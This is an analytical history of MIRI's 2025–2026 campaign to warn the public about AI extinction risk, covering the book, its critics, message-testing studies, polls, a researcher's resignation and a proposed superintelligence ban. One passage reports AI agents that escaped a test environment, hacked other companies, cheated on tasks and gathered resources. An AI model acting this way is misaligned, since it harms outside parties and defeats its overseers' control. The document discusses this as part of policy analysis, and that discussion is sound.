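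In MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued for speaking plainly, because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat it as shameful. At one dinner, he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest guest said that AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that he himself worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

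Soares's friends offered SB 1047 as a counterexample. This California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted it to mention extinction openly and carry stronger penalties. The legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it anyway. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, and that politicians could sense something was off. He admitted that the events had confirmed what each of them already thought. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander noted the coincidence that the moderates and MIRI each sincerely believed their own message and also thought it was better public relations.

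MIRI's staff also disagreed about audiences. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that senior people knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand the argument, while the new writers were used to teaching ordinary readers. Each group doubted that the other's drafts would work. Duleba came to see this as a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team began testing messages on people, which nobody had done with the 1996 outline.

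### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book is about 60,000 words long, less than a tenth of the length of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and Soares described it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* as concise and "aimed at a broad audience". The book argues that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a result.

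*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list of combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 in hardcover. Neither the publisher nor MIRI seems to have released a sales figure. A LessWrong reader commenting on the post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* pointed out that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant. The ranking is weak evidence of public interest, because Soares had spent the summer asking supporters to order early so that the book would enter the list. Early orders usually count towards the first week's sales, so a few thousand committed readers can raise a book's ranking considerably.

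Reviews of the book were divided. Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that the *New York Times* reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual. *The New Yorker* put it among the best books of the year. The economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon endorsed it. Soares was most impressed by the national security professionals. Of the seven or so he approached, five gave strong praise and one gave qualified praise. This shows that some serious people will put their names to a blunt message. But many of the famous people he wrote to never answered, and several members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

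MIRI (2025) thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. Its staff found conversations with policymakers more productive than a year before, and some members of Congress told them that the book had influenced their thinking. Interviews with the book's authors had received millions of views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. Nobody seems to have surveyed people before and after they read it. Any effect on the general public was too small to appear in the answers to Pew's main question, which have changed little since 2023.

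The book cost MIRI far more than it earned. In 2000 Yudkowsky had thought that mass evangelism would have to wait for at least $100 million, but MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026. His other prediction about money was more accurate. MIRI now addresses the general public, but it can still rely mainly on a few rich supporters. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave a total of $1.8 million, and then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

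### Objections to its certainty and tone

Critics objected most to the certainty of the title. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called its claim extraordinary and complained that it rested on a chain of thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argued in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that nothing could count against the authors' case. If today's systems behave badly, the authors can say they predicted it, and if the systems behave well, that the danger comes later.

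Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easier to predict than the route to them. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go, or that a beginner will lose to a chess program without knowing the moves. The comparison works only if the outcome of building a superintelligence is equally well understood. People know that ice melts in hot water because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. A better reply is that someone who proposes to build a machine that might kill everybody should have to show that it is safe. On that view, a thought experiment can justify caution even if it can't establish what the machine would do.

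Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari still thought that a "serial doom-monger" could be right. That record is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky's dates less, but it is little evidence of whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence.

Clara Collier made a more technical criticism in *Asterisk* magazine, which a reader quoted at length under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. She found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but less coherent. The argument that humanity gets only one try depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very quickly, she wrote, and the book does little to show that it will. In 2000 Yudkowsky advised leaving Good's feedback loop out of introductory articles because it frightened people, and it still seems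 hard to fit into a book for beginners.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* qualifies its title more than many critics allowed. It says that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, and that people can still prevent this. A year later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares called everyone's death "the most likely outcome", which is weaker than the book's title. He wrote that a milder version, at least a 10% chance of extinction, was now mainstream among AI researchers. Even 10% would be enough for most people to want a halt, so the certainty adds little to the practical case and gives critics an easy target. Soares accepted that a tone that seems arrogant annoys people and can cause a backlash, and said that by courage he meant being open about the content.

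### Experiments on warnings

Noah Wilson tested four short texts in 2025. He recruited 20 friends and relatives and then 80 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person spent about three minutes on one of the four:

- a summary of experts' worries
- an explanation of how machines take goals literally
- an analogy for superintelligence
- a story in which people gradually lose control

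79% of readers said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. The story did best and the explanation of goals did worst, though the differences could easily have been due to chance.

Wilson's study cannot show that short texts have a moderate effect on concern, as he concluded. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and he asked people how much they had changed, so some, especially relatives, may have answered politely. His effect size of 0.228 measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it would be the same if all four had made everyone twice as worried.

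In better-controlled experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different kinds of news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. People worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe both before and after reading the headlines.

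A live event seemed to have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Judging from the test statistics, just under 90 people answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their views most. But people who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. They also answered the second survey soon after hearing the speakers, and the study had no comparison group.

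None of this shows how long a warning's effect lasts, and experience with political advertising suggests it may not be long. In 2006, a campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly choose where and when to run about $2 million of its advertisements. The advertisements won a lot of support, but most of it disappeared within a week or so. People who keep seeing a message in the news may remember it longer, which is why MIRI wants newsletters and regular interviews as well as a book.

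The choice of messenger also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to show what convinces them. The first script argued that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. People supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to mention extinction. MIRI needs to mention it because it wants a much more drastic policy.

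### What a minute of attention costs

By 2025 several YouTube channels were explaining AI risk to large audiences, and donors wanted to know which to support. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared the channels by minutes watched per dollar. They adjusted the minutes for audience quality, how faithfully the videos conveyed their message, and how important that message was.

Suppose a video costs $50,000 and 500,000 people watch it for an average of eight minutes. Before any adjustments, that is 4 million viewer-minutes at 1.25 cents each. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people to read for three minutes each, or about 52 cents per reader-minute, though that also covered their answers.

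Suppose that a podcast for congressional staff costs $6,000 an episode and 2,000 people listen for an hour. Each minute of listening costs 5 cents, four times as much as a minute of the video. The podcast is the better choice for anyone who considers a minute of a staff member's attention more than four times as valuable as an ordinary viewer's, and the choice depends far more on that judgement than on the costs.

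Neither figure measures how the videos affected viewers. Some viewers already agreed, some were distracted, and some would otherwise have watched another video on the same subject. A minute that leaves a viewer bored or hostile counts as much as one that changes their mind. Averages can also mislead a donor who funds the next video, because one lucky hit may account for most of a channel's views.

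### Polls on pausing and banning

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, but later polls by others had fairly similar results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. Overall, 68% were in favour and 25% opposed, and even among Republicans 63% were in favour. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could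 Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, wrote that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

Very few of the 2,051 respondents to a CBS News poll in mid-September wanted to stop AI completely. They could still oppose superintelligence, since it does not exist yet and opposing it would not mean giving up their chatbots. Most respondents wanted to slow AI down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Those two goals are harder to reconcile, unless China slows down too.

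However, agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. In ABC News' October poll, a third of people saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, but far more saw a high risk of hacking (73%), lost jobs (65%), people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater inequality (54%). Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. Most people therefore take MIRI's main subject seriously, but few rank it first, even among the dangers of AI.

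The gap was wider in 2023, when a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited by Wilson, found that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all. Worry matters more to politicians than agreement does. If 68 of 100 voters support a ban and 25 oppose it, but only two on each side care enough to change their vote, a candidate gains nothing by supporting the ban. If ten supporters care that much, supporting it could decide the election.

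### Coxon and the summer of 2026

The biggest burst of attention came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Within minutes a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). View counts don't measure how many people read and believed the post, but politicians noticed it. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican loyal to Trump, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Yudkowsky, who had tried for years "with little luck" to get such attention, wished everybody a happy Coxon Day.

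Besides Coxon, another cause was an incident in July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that cheated on tasks and gathered resources, and say the full story was much worse than OpenAI's first account. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI doom, spent part of an October interview on the "vibe shift" that followed (topics listed in Shapira (2026), *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Engagious was rewriting its messages when the details came out, and changed its script.

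The dates help separate these causes. Data for Progress found that two-thirds of voters supported a ban in a poll published the day after Coxon resigned, so it had probably finished its interviews before the resignation. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life got almost the same answers in late September as in March. Coxon's resignation and the hacking incident seem to have changed what politicians and journalists talked about more than what the public thought. This is only a partial test, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and after these events.

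Campaigners can still claim some credit, because they had developed the argument that Coxon put into one post, and politicians who had heard it before could respond within days. Coxon probably added credibility. He had worked at both leading companies and was giving up his job, whereas Yudkowsky had been making similar claims for two decades and the heads of the companies profit from AI. That would fit the older experiments on trusted sources, though nobody has tested it on Coxon's post.

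People's own use of AI explains less, since use had grown without changing overall concern. CBS News also found that more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder. But those who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, so fear for jobs may make people more willing to believe the larger warning.

Public attention can also disappear. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how the world "moved on" after the open letters of 2023 and people began using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Wilson recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, the press covered it as a corporate drama and mostly ignored safety.

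### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have prompted it. According to Common Dreams, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw programs that can outthink people and resist being switched off. Companies would also have to stop work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill was introduced in September and had not become law by early December. By then, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Still, a senator was now sponsoring a proposal that only MIRI and a few allies had supported in 2023.

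Public pressure can produce a bad law, and the bill's critics think it already has. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. The narrower ban, on AI improving AI, has a similar problem. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so the law has to define how much help is too much. If it covers ordinary programming tools, their users will oppose it.

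MIRI worries more about the opposite failure, a law so weak that politicians can claim to have acted while companies carry on. SB 1047 suggests this could happen. Public opinion can make Congress act, but other people have to write the law, and voters are poorly placed to prevent either mistake. Those who told Data for Progress that they supported SB 1047 had heard a short description of it and had not studied its definitions.

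A national ban might also just move the work abroad. MIRI therefore wants an international agreement, and its governance team has published a draft. MIRI is also asking governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical power to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to. Preparing the agreement and the off-switch before the public demands them would leave time to find mistakes. A good critic can find a serious fault quickly, as Yudkowsky did in Hibbard's draft, but frightened legislators may act before critics have reviewed a proposal.
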